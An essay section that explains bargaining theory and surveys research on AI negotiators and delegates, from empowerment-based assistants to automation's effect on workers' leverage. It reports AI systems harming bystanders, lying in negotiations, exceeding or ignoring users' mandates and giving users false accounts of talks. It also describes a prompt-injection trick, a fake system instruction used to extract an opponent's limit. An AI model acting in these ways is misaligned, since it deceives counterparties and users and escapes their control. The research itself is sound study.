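Yang and colleagues examined some of the worst cases. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze people froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user, perhaps because her movements made the user's progress harder to predict. Empowerment assistants had less reason to do this because they already modelled her movements as random.

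The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score around 50 per cent by chance. Five of the eight figures are between 43 and 61 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison with a random assistant may also make the empowerment assistants in the bottom row look less harmful than they are, because a random assistant with the power to freeze people would sometimes use it. The layouts all start with the user hemmed in, so the results don't show how often bystanders would lose out in ordinary shared spaces. They do show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being instructed to, and that the harm depends heavily on the assistant's objective.

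Yang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, the ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their goals significantly less often. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in a busy street.

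### Adding up power across people

A sum has another weakness, because it doesn't matter who has the power. Heitzig and Potham instead penalise inequality. In its simplest form, their score for two people with *W*₁ and *W*₂ bits is

−(2^−*W*₁ + 2^−*W*₂).

In a deterministic world, this means dividing 1 by each person's number of options, adding the results and making the total negative. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose the tenant and her neighbour start with two options each, and an assistant can make any of three changes.

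| | Tenant | Neighbour | Sum of bits | Score with inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit (2 options) | 1 bit (2 options) | 2 | −1.00 |
| Change A | 0 bits (1 option) | 4 bits (16 options) | 4 | −1.06 |
| Change B | 1 bit (2 options) | 3 bits (8 options) | 4 | −0.63 |
| Change C | 2 bits (4 options) | 2 bits (4 options) | 4 | −0.50 |

An assistant that maximised the sum would rate all three changes equally. With the penalty, it would prefer C and would do nothing rather than choose A, which leaves the tenant with no choice at all. Heitzig and Potham set the strength of the penalty to protect a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away subtracts 0.5 points, and giving more options to a neighbour who already has two always adds less than 0.5, however many she gets.

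However, this protects the tenant only against one neighbour's gains. If two neighbours each went from 2 options to 16 while she lost her last choice, the score would improve from −1.5 to about −1.13, and the assistant would go ahead. With a stronger penalty, more people would have to gain before it did so. Multiplying each *W* in the formula by ten, for example, raises the number needed from two to 1,024, which is still few people in a city. If society wants to guarantee everyone some minimum of choice, it needs a separate rule that applies whatever the total score is.

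The penalty can also look harsh toward people who have many options. At its original strength, it would cut one person's options from 1,024 to 32 to raise another's from 2 to about 2.14. The 2026 version of the theory deliberately favors people with few options because it is mainly meant to address disempowerment, and it gives almost no weight to extremely powerful people. Whether that is fair is a political question, and whoever sets the penalty's strength decides it for everyone the assistant affects.

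Personal assistants may never reach that stage. Even training on the plain sum made Yang and colleagues' assistant less useful to its own user. A tenant looking for a flat has little reason to choose an assistant that leaves viewings free for strangers.

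## What bargaining power consists of, and what a tool can change

People who have other options can usually ask for more, so giving a person more options can also get her a better deal. Economists' standard formula for how much better separates the effect of negotiating skill from the effect of each side's alternatives. An AI tool that improves one may not improve the other.

### The formula

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can both gain from a deal but have to agree on how to split the gain. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. He assumed that they were "equal in bargaining skill". A later version drops this assumption and gives each party a bargaining weight. If a worker and a firm are dividing money, her pay is

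*x* = *d* + *α*(*Y* − *d* − *f*).

- *d* is her fallback.
- *f* is the firm's fallback.
- *Y* is what the two produce together.
- *Y* − *d* − *f* is the surplus, the value an agreement creates beyond the sum of the fallbacks.
- *α* is her bargaining weight, the share of the surplus she obtains, between 0 and 1.

This is the value of *x* that maximizes (*x* − *d*)ᵅ(*Y* − *x* − *f*)¹⁻ᵅ. When *α* is one half, it is Nash's original solution.

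Say the worker and the firm produce 100 a day together. Without a deal, she would earn 30 elsewhere and the firm would make 40, so the surplus is 30. With a weight of 0.3 she gets 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 39, and with a weight of 0.6 she gets 48. No negotiator can get her more than 60, because the firm would then do better without her.

### Patience, information and commitment

Nash's solution doesn't explain why one party has more weight than another. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, offered an explanation by modelling bargaining as a series of alternating offers in which both parties lose something by waiting. The best offer is just good enough that the other side would rather accept it than wait a round and make a counter-offer. A patient party loses little by waiting, so it can hold out for a better offer. In theory both sides can work this out in advance, so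 they agree at once and the more patient one gets more.

If the offers follow each other quickly, it hardly matters who goes first, and the worker's weight is

*α* = *r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which she and the firm discount delayed money. If she is behind on her rent and discounts it at 7 per cent a month, while the firm discounts it at 3 per cent, her weight is 3/(7 + 3) = 0.3. Savings that lowered her rate to 2 per cent would raise her weight to 0.6 and her pay from 39 to 48, even if she negotiated no better than before. An AI delegate can haggle all night without getting tired, but she still has to pay the rent.

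The result depends on what makes delay costly. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, describes a version in which each side bears a fixed cost per round. The side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. If the parties instead worry that the talks might suddenly collapse, their weights become roughly equal, and the worker gets 45.

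Information matters too, because people bargain on what they believe. A worker who thinks she could earn only 20 elsewhere, when the true figure is 30, might settle for 32 instead of 39. Such mistakes are common. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared German workers' expectations with what happened to colleagues who had lost their jobs and found new ones. Workers whose pay would change by 10 per cent if they had to move expected a change of only about 1 per cent. Those in low-paying firms tended to underestimate what they could earn elsewhere.

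A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off. If the worker could make herself unable to accept less than 55, the firm would pay 55, because the remaining 45 is still more than its fallback of 40. People find this hard to do, because the other side can ignore a final offer if the person making it would obviously be better off giving in later.

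*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, including conditional ones. A delegate that could prove it was unable to accept less than 55 might get the worker 55. But if the firm's delegate had already committed to paying no more than 45, there would be no deal, and the two sides would lose the surplus of 30 they could have shared.

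### When automation changes the fallbacks

Now suppose the firm buys an AI system that can do most of the worker's job. The firm's fallback rises from 40 to 70. Other employers buy similar systems, so her fallback drops from 30 to 10. The firm and the worker still produce 100 together, which leaves a surplus of 20.

| Worker's bargaining weight | Pay before automation | Pay after automation |
|---|---|---|
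| 0.3 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 22 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 |

After automation, even a perfect negotiator with a weight of 1 gets her only 30. Before automation, an unskilled one got her 39, and she could have earned 30 by walking away. Negotiating skill affects how a surplus is divided, but it can't replace lost leverage, the advantage a party has when its own fallback is good and the other side's is poor. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and unions to lose leverage in this way as firms gain AI alternatives to them. If the firm's fallback rose above 90, there would be no surplus left and no deal for a negotiator to improve.

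AI might also make the worker more productive, which would help her. But with a weight of 0.3, their joint output would have to rise from 100 to about 177 to keep her pay at 39. The gain would also have to depend on her, because if the firm could get the same increase from AI alone, its fallback would rise as well.

The formula also implies that poor negotiators have more to gain from better alternatives than good negotiators do. When the worker's fallback falls by 1, her pay falls by 1 − *α*, and when the firm's fallback rises by 1, her pay falls by *α*, so a lower *α* makes her pay depend more on her own fallback. With *α* at 0.3, the drop in her fallback lowers her pay by 14 and the rise in the firm's lowers it by 9.

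### Tools that change leverage

A tool could search for other employers. If it found the worker a job that paid 25, her fallback would rise from 10 to 25 and her pay from 16 to 26.5, which is more than she would gain by doubling her weight. She would do better still if two employers bid for her. Her current firm would pay up to 30 rather than lose her. If a rival would pay up to 28, the firm has to offer at least 28 to keep her, however badly she negotiates. But a search tool can't find an employer who needs her if they have all automated the work, and the firm can use a similar tool to find other workers.

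Tools could also make it easier to leave. Perhaps another job pays 20, but the applications, paperwork and retraining make it worth only 10 to her. An assistant that halved that loss would raise her fallback from 10 to 15 and her pay from 16 to 19.5.

Evidence from Austria casts doubt on how reliable these gains are. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studied four reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not others. Research on how firms share their profits suggests that workers' bargaining weight is only about 0.1, so their pay should depend heavily on their fallbacks. On that basis, the paper calculated that each extra dollar of benefits should have raised wages by 24 to 48 cents. It estimated that wages actually rose by less than one cent, and its preferred analysis ruled out an increase of more than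 three cents.

One explanation is that few people would quit their jobs to live on benefits. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that an alternative affects a deal only if its holder would take it. Their experiment fitted this prediction better than the usual formula. Suppose the worker and the firm are equally patient and neither earns anything while they talk. Before automation they would split the 100 evenly, since 50 is better than either side's alternative. After automation the firm could leave and make 70, so she would have to accept 30. Finding her a job that paid 25 wouldn't raise her share, because she wouldn't take it. But this can't fully explain the Austrian results, because wages barely responded even among people hired out of unemployment, for whom benefits were a real alternative.

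Actual job openings seem to help more. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon (2019) used Danish records to study what happened to a worker when her former colleagues' firms were hiring, since she was likely to hear about those jobs. Ten new positions at such firms made her about 15 per cent more likely to change jobs that month and raised her earnings by about $50 over the year. Workers who stayed in their jobs gained about a fifth as much as those who moved. The effect on professionals was nearly five times the effect on the least skilled, so a tool that passed on job leads might do least for the people with the least bargaining power.

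It is hard to tell how much of the link between pay and alternatives is causal. In *The Value of Outside Options*, Barrela (2026) found that when the other firms in a worker's market were 10 per cent better, real wages were about 3 per cent higher. The relationship reversed once he accounted for market-wide shocks.

A simpler tool would tell people what others earn. In an online experiment, the German study's team told some workers the average wage of similar people in the same labour market. The workers revised their beliefs about what they could earn elsewhere. For every 10 percentage points by which those beliefs rose, the stated probability of quitting rose by 2.6 points. Workers also changed their plans for negotiating, but the team asked about these plans at the end of the same survey, so the experiment doesn't show how many workers later asked for a raise or got one.

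### Bargaining together

Workers can gain leverage by organising, because a firm that can easily replace one worker may find it hard to replace a hundred at once. Suppose the firm would make 70 if any one worker left, but only 40 per worker if they all left together. Bargaining as a group lowers the firm's fallback, so the surplus is 100 − 10 − 40 = 50 per worker. With a weight of 0.3, each worker gets 25 instead of 16.

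This works only while the firm needs the group. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms can copy AI systems for the cost of computing power, whereas people take years to train. If a firm can replace a hundred workers as easily as one, its fallback stays at 70 per worker, and even a perfectly united group can't get more than 30 each. Tenants may be in a stronger position than workers, since a landlord who automates the leasing office still needs people to pay the rent.

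AI could make organising easier by finding people with the same complaint, drafting a shared demand and tracking who has agreed to what. The harder problem is free-riding, where people enjoy what a group wins without contributing. Suppose a hundred workers would each gain 9 a day from a successful campaign, and joining costs 1 a day in dues. If one more member raises the chance of success by one percentage point, joining is worth 0.09 a day to her. That is less than her dues, so she has a reason to stay out, even though her joining is worth 9 a day to the group as a whole.

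A tool could collect pledges to strike that take effect only if, say, 60 people sign, so nobody would risk being one of only three strikers. But a worker who expects 60 others to sign would still do better by not signing. A tool could also reduce dues by making administration cheaper, but strikers would still lose their wages.

American labour law provides a partial test of how much free-riding matters. American unions negotiate for everyone in the workplaces they represent, including non-members. NBER's *Impacts of Right-to-Work Laws on Unionization and Wages* explains that the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act allowed states to pass "right-to-work" laws, under which nobody has to pay union dues. Workers in those states can therefore get the benefits of a union contract for free.

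Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, found that right-to-work laws reduce both union membership and wages. They used the laws to estimate that unions raise pay by about 42 per cent (0.35 log points), while a simpler comparison gave about 17 per cent (0.16 log points). The higher estimate assumes that the laws affect wages only by shrinking unions. The researchers suspect this is wrong, because non-union firms may also pay more when they fear their workers will organise. If so, 42 per cent is too high.

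In *The Effects of “Right to Work” Laws on Wages*, Rinz looked at the years after the Taft-Hartley Act and concluded that the average effect on wages was probably small and slightly negative, with some evidence of larger losses where unions were strong. So right-to-work laws probably lower pay, but by an uncertain amount. These unions also had legal backing that an organising app wouldn't provide, because American employers have a legal duty to bargain with a union once their workers have formally chosen it.

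Free-riding should be less of a problem for a buyers' group, which can limit a discount to people who sign up. A data cooperative, whose members jointly sell access to their personal data, has less bargaining power when a company needs data from only a few thousand people, because the company can buy from those who haven't joined.

Groups also have to divide what they win, and the formula for two parties doesn't help with that. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model with three reasonably patient players in which any division can be a stable outcome.

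### Doubtful assumptions

The formula assumes that both sides bargain, but many people face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Caldwell and Harmon's estimates suggest that some firms set a wage and refuse to renegotiate it, and that renegotiation is more common for highly skilled workers. If a firm won't negotiate, a delegate can help a worker only by finding her another job.

Treating the bargaining weight as a measure of skill is also a stretch. In Rubinstein's model the weight comes from patience, and both players already negotiate perfectly. Economists who estimate it from wage data can't separate skill from patience, custom or the law. Researchers therefore can't use the theory to predict how much a better AI negotiator would raise someone's bargaining weight, and have to find out by experiment.

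The models in this section also assume that each side knows what the other would accept. When the sides don't know this, talks can fail even though both would gain from a deal, and a better alternative can hurt the side that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows this for a seller who can break off talks and sell elsewhere. Buyers who don't value the good highly can signal this by replying slowly, and the seller's option to leave limits how long they can delay.

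Finally, the example treats the surplus as fixed, but a good negotiator can sometimes increase it. If working from home is worth 8 a day to the worker and costs the firm 2, adding it to the contract raises the surplus after automation from 20 to 26. With a weight of 0.3, her deal is then worth 17.8 instead of 16. With a weight of 1, it is worth 36, which is still less than the 39 that an unskilled negotiator got her before automation.

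## How well AI systems negotiate

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems negotiate, and some call the results superhuman. "Superhuman" could mean that an AI beats average people, beats experts, or comes close to the best result theoretically possible. Even an AI that beats every expert could miss much of the value that a deal might have created.

### Creating value and claiming it

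*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators based on business-school exercises, distinguishes creating value, which means raising the total surplus, from claiming value, which means raising one's own share of it. People often confuse these two skills.

In the earlier example, the worker and the firm had a surplus of 20 after automation, or 26 if her contract let her work from home. A negotiator who wins her half the surplus but overlooks working from home gains her 10, so she is slightly better off with one who thinks of it and wins her a smaller share, since 40 per cent of 26 is 10.4.

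An experiment in which two copies of an AI negotiate with each other can measure how much value they create, but not how much either would claim from a person. Any larger share for one copy comes out of the other's.

### The chip game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a trading game for which they could calculate the best possible result. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, and versions of the game have two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. Each player learns privately what a chip of each other colour is worth to her, a random amount between 10 cents and $1.

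The game lasts nine turns, three for each player. On her turn, a player offers some chips of one colour in exchange for some of another, and the other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade. At the end, each player earns the amount by which her chips have risen in value.

Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ana trades five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and Ben gains $2.00. If she asks for eight green chips instead, she gains $3.00 and he gains 50 cents. The total gain is $3.50 either way, so the price only determines how they split it.

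Ana and Ben have to trade more chips to create more value. If Ana traded all ten of her blue chips to Ben, the total gain would be $7.00. But at the higher rate she asks for, Ben would have to give her 16 green chips, and he starts with only ten. By claiming more of the value for herself, Ana can prevent them from creating all that is available.

Qian and colleagues scored each group by dividing its total gains by the largest total possible if every player's chip values were public and nobody ended up worse off. No bargaining procedure can guarantee that maximum when players have a reason to hide those values, so even very good players should expect to fall short.

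In the three-colour version, groups of people reached 59 per cent of the maximum and groups of language models reached 62 per cent. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, and GPT-4o did better. The best players were Bayesian agents, programs written specially for this game, which reached between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the version. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of the values the other players might place on their chips, and it proposes whichever trade has the highest expected gain for itself. Other players often rejected its proposals, but each time someone accepted or rejected an offer, the agent crossed out the values that didn't fit.

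People and language models got similar scores in different ways. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. People preferred trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, but these can waste value. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 60 cents to the seller and 90 cents to the buyer. The seller would refuse to swap one blue chip for one green chip because she would lose 10 cents. If she traded two blue chips for three green ones, each player would gain 30 cents.

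Qian and colleagues never put people and AI in the same group. A generous agent does well among other generous agents, but a greedy opponent might exploit it.

### The origin of one "superhuman" claim

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues built a better agent for the same game. In simulations, groups containing only this agent reached 0.595 (±0.024) of the maximum surplus, compared with 0.537 (±0.024) for groups containing only people. The paper calls the agent superhuman because of this difference.

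The claim is therefore only that the agent created more value than average people, in this case 72 recruited online, in a single game. It could depend on the version of the game, since Qian and colleagues' human groups reached 59 per cent with three colours. The agent still left about 40 per cent of the possible gains unrealised. The Bayesian agents left much less, though perhaps in a different version.

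The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Qian and colleagues had dropped because it couldn't reliably propose valid trades. The improvement came from more elaborate prompts, so a negotiator's skill depends on both the model and how developers set it up. The agent's usefulness also depends on whether people choose to use it, and many didn't when Zhu and colleagues offered it as an adviser, a coach or a delegate.

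### GPT-5 against business students

None of these experiments tests AI against people who negotiate for a living. *PieArena* comes closest, with GPT-5 negotiating against students who were finishing negotiation courses at an elite American business school.

The first contest was over the price of a property, with the student always selling and GPT-5 always buying. Bargaining over a single price leaves no room to create value, so the contest tested only how well each side could claim it. GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average over 68 negotiations. The second contest was over a job offer with several terms to settle. The students took 53.8 per cent over 40 negotiations, a lead that could be due to chance.

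It is hard to say why GPT-5 did worse the second time. A negotiation with several issues may suit people better, but the students had also just had lessons on this type of negotiation, and it was their final assignment, whereas the property sale was a classroom exercise.

Of the results here, the property result comes closest to measuring a bargaining weight. If two students would have split the surplus evenly, and GPT-5 would do as well for the worker against her firm as it did in the property negotiation, her weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6. Her pay after automation would rise from 20 to about 22, still far less than she earned before.

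*PieArena* also tested how much value negotiators create. Pairs of students negotiated another job offer and reached 87.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus on average. Pairs of the same AI model also did the exercise, first unaided and then with software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round.

| Model | Share of maximum surplus, without added software | With added software |
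|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without the added software. Without it, the bottom three models in the table did significantly worse than the students, but no model did with it. The student average comes from only 23 pairs, so small differences from it mean little.

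AI negotiators may claim more value partly by being willing to bluff. When models negotiated with one another, an AI judge found more lies in talks about price alone than in talks about several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying, for example, was 50 per cent in the price-only talks and 23 per cent in the others. A buyer who invents a cheaper offer elsewhere is hard to catch, and models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the value. A person who uses such an agent may get a better price, but may also be held responsible for what it said.

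The researchers defend their choice of opponents by citing earlier work in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals. That may be true when both sides get all their facts from an instruction sheet. A professional property buyer also knows the street, the seller's lawyer and recent sale prices of similar buildings, but such knowledge could not help anyone in the exercise.

AI systems have a longer record in games that combine negotiation with strategy. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. Winning at Diplomacy takes planning as well as negotiation, so Cicero's results are a poor guide to how well it would negotiate a lease.

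### What 180,000 negotiations between AI agents show

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) used a competition to find out what makes some AI negotiators better than others. In February 2025, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

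Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents gained more for themselves and created more value, and their opponents rated the experience more highly.

Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents gained less than others from the rental and job contracts, and they no longer created significantly more value. Warmth helped mainly by making talks less likely to break down. Dominant agents reached fewer deals but claimed more in the ones they reached.

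Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and gains 45 from each, while a dominant agent reaches a deal 70 per cent of the time and gains 55. The warm agent gains 40.5 on average and the dominant one 38.5, so the higher deal rate roughly offsets the smaller gain per deal. A firm with thousands of suppliers could reasonably use either, but a tenant with one lease has more reason to avoid the dominant agent's 30 per cent chance of no deal.

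MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two AI negotiators. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, and then to use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it.

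People wrote the instructions as they liked, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways, and the competition can't prove that adding warmth to a given agent would improve its results. More importantly, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Gradual disempowerment would put many people in this position. If a worker's fallback has dropped to 10, her employer has little to lose if its agent is cold to her.

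Two other agents succeeded with methods that few people could use. The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its goals, the value of each issue and its walk-away point before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Negotiation teachers have long recommended this kind of preparation, but hardly anyone has the patience to do it every time.

"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, hiding instructions to an AI inside an ordinary message. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Many opponents complied. A person would probably have recognised the trick. An AI delegate needs its user's maximum price to negotiate for her, so anyone who tricks it into revealing that price can take most of her surplus. Opponents rated Inject+Voss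 in the bottom 4 per cent of agents to deal with.

### Where AI agents lose value

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares AI agents with a mathematical solution to measure how far they are from negotiating perfectly, which comparisons with people or other agents can't show. In its model supply chain, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a shop resells them for 60. The shop knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and they earn nothing if they fail.

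The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after each offer it receives. For instance, the seller might learn from a small order that demand is low. Two perfect negotiators would always agree within two rounds, with an average of 1.25.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main comparison, the agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and created 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. The strongest model from each company averaged 98.9 per cent of that surplus, and the weakest averaged 91.0 per cent. The setting was simpler than most real negotiations, because Liang and Xu told the agents the profit formulas, the possible levels of demand and the odds of each.

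The biggest theoretical loss came from delay. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, and the strongest models took longer than the weakest. In the bargaining model, each extra round reduces a deal's value. Delay removed between 21 and 34 per cent of the maximum surplus, depending on how fast the value fell. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, because a round between two AI agents takes seconds. The loss would be real if a manager had to approve each offer and took a day to do it.

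Weaker models made a more worrying mistake by agreeing to deals in which one side lost money. They did this in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. Suppose a shop that can sell only about 40 units buys 80 for 3,600. It takes in about 2,400 from customers and loses 1,200. The seller spends 2,400 on production and makes 1,200, so their combined profit is zero. With an order of 40 units, it would have been about 960.

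When a firm knows its costs, a simple check on profits before signing would catch this mistake. Such a check would be harder to write for a tenant, who may not have decided how much money a quiet street or a short walk to work is worth.

Patience mattered most for how the agents split the surplus, as Rubinstein's theory predicts. The patience levels in the agents' instructions explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could account for. This suggests that a user could get a better deal by telling her delegate to act more patient than she is. But each agent's instructions also stated the other side's patience as a fact. A real landlord would have no such assurance, and he might not believe that a tenant's delegate could wait if he knew her lease ended on Friday.

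The split of the surplus also depended on the model, even when the same model played both sides. Buyers got 40 per cent on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. Against itself, Qwen was therefore much better at buying than selling. Someone who wanted help selling a car couldn't learn this from a single score for negotiating skill.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), however, compared four language models with people and found that stronger models negotiated no better than weaker ones. The models tended to stay at one end of the range of possible deals regardless of their leverage, whereas people adapted to the situation. An agent that did this would represent its user poorly, asking for too little when the user had a strong fallback or too much when the user had a weak one. Liang and Xu tested more models but gave both sides a fallback of zero,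 so their experiment couldn't reveal this weakness. Their results are good evidence that stronger models create more value when given the relevant facts, but it is less certain that those models also make proper use of a person's fallback.

### Why persuasion is only part of negotiation

The best evidence that AI can beat experts comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them.

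AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent years raising money for the charity.

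The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The advantage should shrink when the other side also uses an AI, which can read and answer just as fast.

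The people in these experiments had no counter-offer or fallback. The persuader never had to decide what to give up, work out what the other side secretly wanted, or walk away from a bad deal. A landlord might fully agree with a tenant's argument and still refuse to lower the rent because someone else will pay it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested.

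Persuasion can still help a negotiator claim value, because a worker who underestimates her alternatives will settle for less. A firm's agent could convince her that nobody else is hiring. The experiments suggest that she might not notice if this were false, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones and hardly affected whether they thought the other side was lying. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, but she would have signed the contract by then.

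## Instructing an AI delegate and keeping control of it

A delegate that negotiates well can still bring its user a deal she doesn't want, because information can get lost or distorted in both directions between them. The delegate works only from what she has told it or let it read, and she usually learns about the negotiation only from its reports.

### A delegation step by step

Suppose the tenant hands her lease renewal to a delegate. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a design in which the delegate first reads the relevant documents and asks her about whatever they leave unclear. With her consent, it could also work out her preferences from her emails, browsing history and social media. An interview misses whatever she doesn't think to mention, such as the job in another city. Her data can also mislead the delegate, because it shows what she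 chose in the past, perhaps when she had less money.

The tenant may not have some of the relevant preferences yet. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, argues that people discover what they want partly by seeing outcomes, so they often can't state their aims fully in advance. She may learn how much she dislikes a three-year commitment only when the landlord proposes one.

The delegate uses this material to build a model of what she wants. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) tested a similar step with "digital twins", AI agents that imitated particular shoppers. The twins closely matched people's decisions about whether to buy anything, but they chose different products. A delegate with this flaw would correctly infer that the tenant wants to renew but pick the wrong lease.

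A user can also limit the delegate's authority. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested mandates with two thresholds. For example, the tenant's delegate could accept any rent up to 1,560, but would have to ask her about rents between 1,560 and 1,600 and refuse anything higher. Liu gave mandates like this to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in simulated refund disputes, sales and other everyday negotiations. The models agreed to something or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model.

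The simulated user sometimes tightened the limit partway through. Of the deals that models reached after this, 15 per cent broke the new limit, and most of those would have satisfied the old one. Liu didn't test leading commercial models and switched off most of the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the best delegates may do better. But a user who changes her mind during a negotiation can't assume that her delegate will follow her new instructions.

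The delegate can then misstate her position when it makes offers. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the same negotiations with agents that received the user's preferences in writing and with agents that had to learn them from a simulated user, whom they could consult throughout and who had to approve the deal. Agents with a simulated user presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for agents given written preferences. One simulated user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Misstating preferences in this way hardly improved results, and it could lose a real user a deal she would have taken.

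AI delegates seemed to do better when they went back to the user with questions. Across seven games and eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. Talking to the user only before the negotiation produced about half of that gain. When the user only replied "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared.

However, the largest gains came in games about a single price or the division of $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where knowing what the user values should matter most, showed no clear gain. The users may have helped mainly by making their agents hold out for more. Also, GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, played the users, and its training may have covered more about bargaining than most tenants know. In another simulation, *HAS-Bench* (2026), success at the same bargaining tasks varied by 63 percentage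 points depending on the simulated user's style of involvement. A delegate that asks every user the same questions at the same points will therefore suit some people badly.

The last step is approval, which gives the user control only if she knows what she is approving. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, users couldn't see the conversation between the agents. In about 13 per cent of negotiations, the agent gave its user a false account of the talks or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the choice of model matters. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. A simple precaution would be to show the tenant the landlord's exact words next to her delegate's summary.

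### The same goal, different instructions

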